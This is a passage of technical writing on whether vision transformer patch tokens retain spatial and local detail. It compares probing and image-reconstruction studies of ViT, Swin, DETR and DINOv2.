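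Raghu and colleagues found poor accuracy for single patch tokens, whereas Ghiasi and colleagues found high accuracy. The small number of labelled images in Raghu and colleagues' tests does not fully explain the difference, because ResNet tokens did well under the same conditions. The transformers in the two studies also differed in patch size and training, which may matter more. Running both tests on the same weights would show whether the models or the methods are responsible.

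High classification accuracy from one token would not prove that the token has lost information about its location. Darcet and colleagues found that the ordinary patch tokens they tested in DINOv2 held information about both class and position, so testing the claim that the last layer discards spatial information requires a test of position as well as class.

Image reconstruction provides indirect evidence that the final tokens retain local detail. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) trained networks to reconstruct the input image from the output of several vision models. With end-to-end training, the mean squared error was 0.0075 for ViT-B/16 and 0.0048 for DeiT III, compared with 0.0178 for the last stage of Swin-B, which merges patches as it goes deeper.

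The comparison with Swin is not quite equal. The final patch tokens of ViT-B/16 contain 196 × 768 = 150,528 numbers, as many as there are colour values in a 224 × 224 image. The last stage of Swin-B has a third as many, so it has to discard or compress more.

Rathjens and colleagues also compared ViT with DETR, an object detector that runs a transformer on the output of a ResNet-50. Reconstructions from DETR lost much more detail and changed objects towards typical shapes and colours. The researchers suggest that ViT keeps each token closely tied to its patch, while DETR spreads the information from each patch over several tokens. Good reconstructions alone cannot establish this, because the reconstruction network for ViT also uses attention and could collect a patch's details from tokens anywhere in the grid. Reconstructing each patch from its own token alone would be a more direct test.

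The rare high-norm tokens that Darcet and colleagues describe are the main exception to this persistent tie. *Beyond Compression* (2026), a study of how much coarse and fine image detail remains accessible in vision models, notes that changes across layers can reflect movement of information between token types as well as information loss. Averaging over all patch tokens would hide this movement, so tests of location should report high-norm and ordinary tokens separately.
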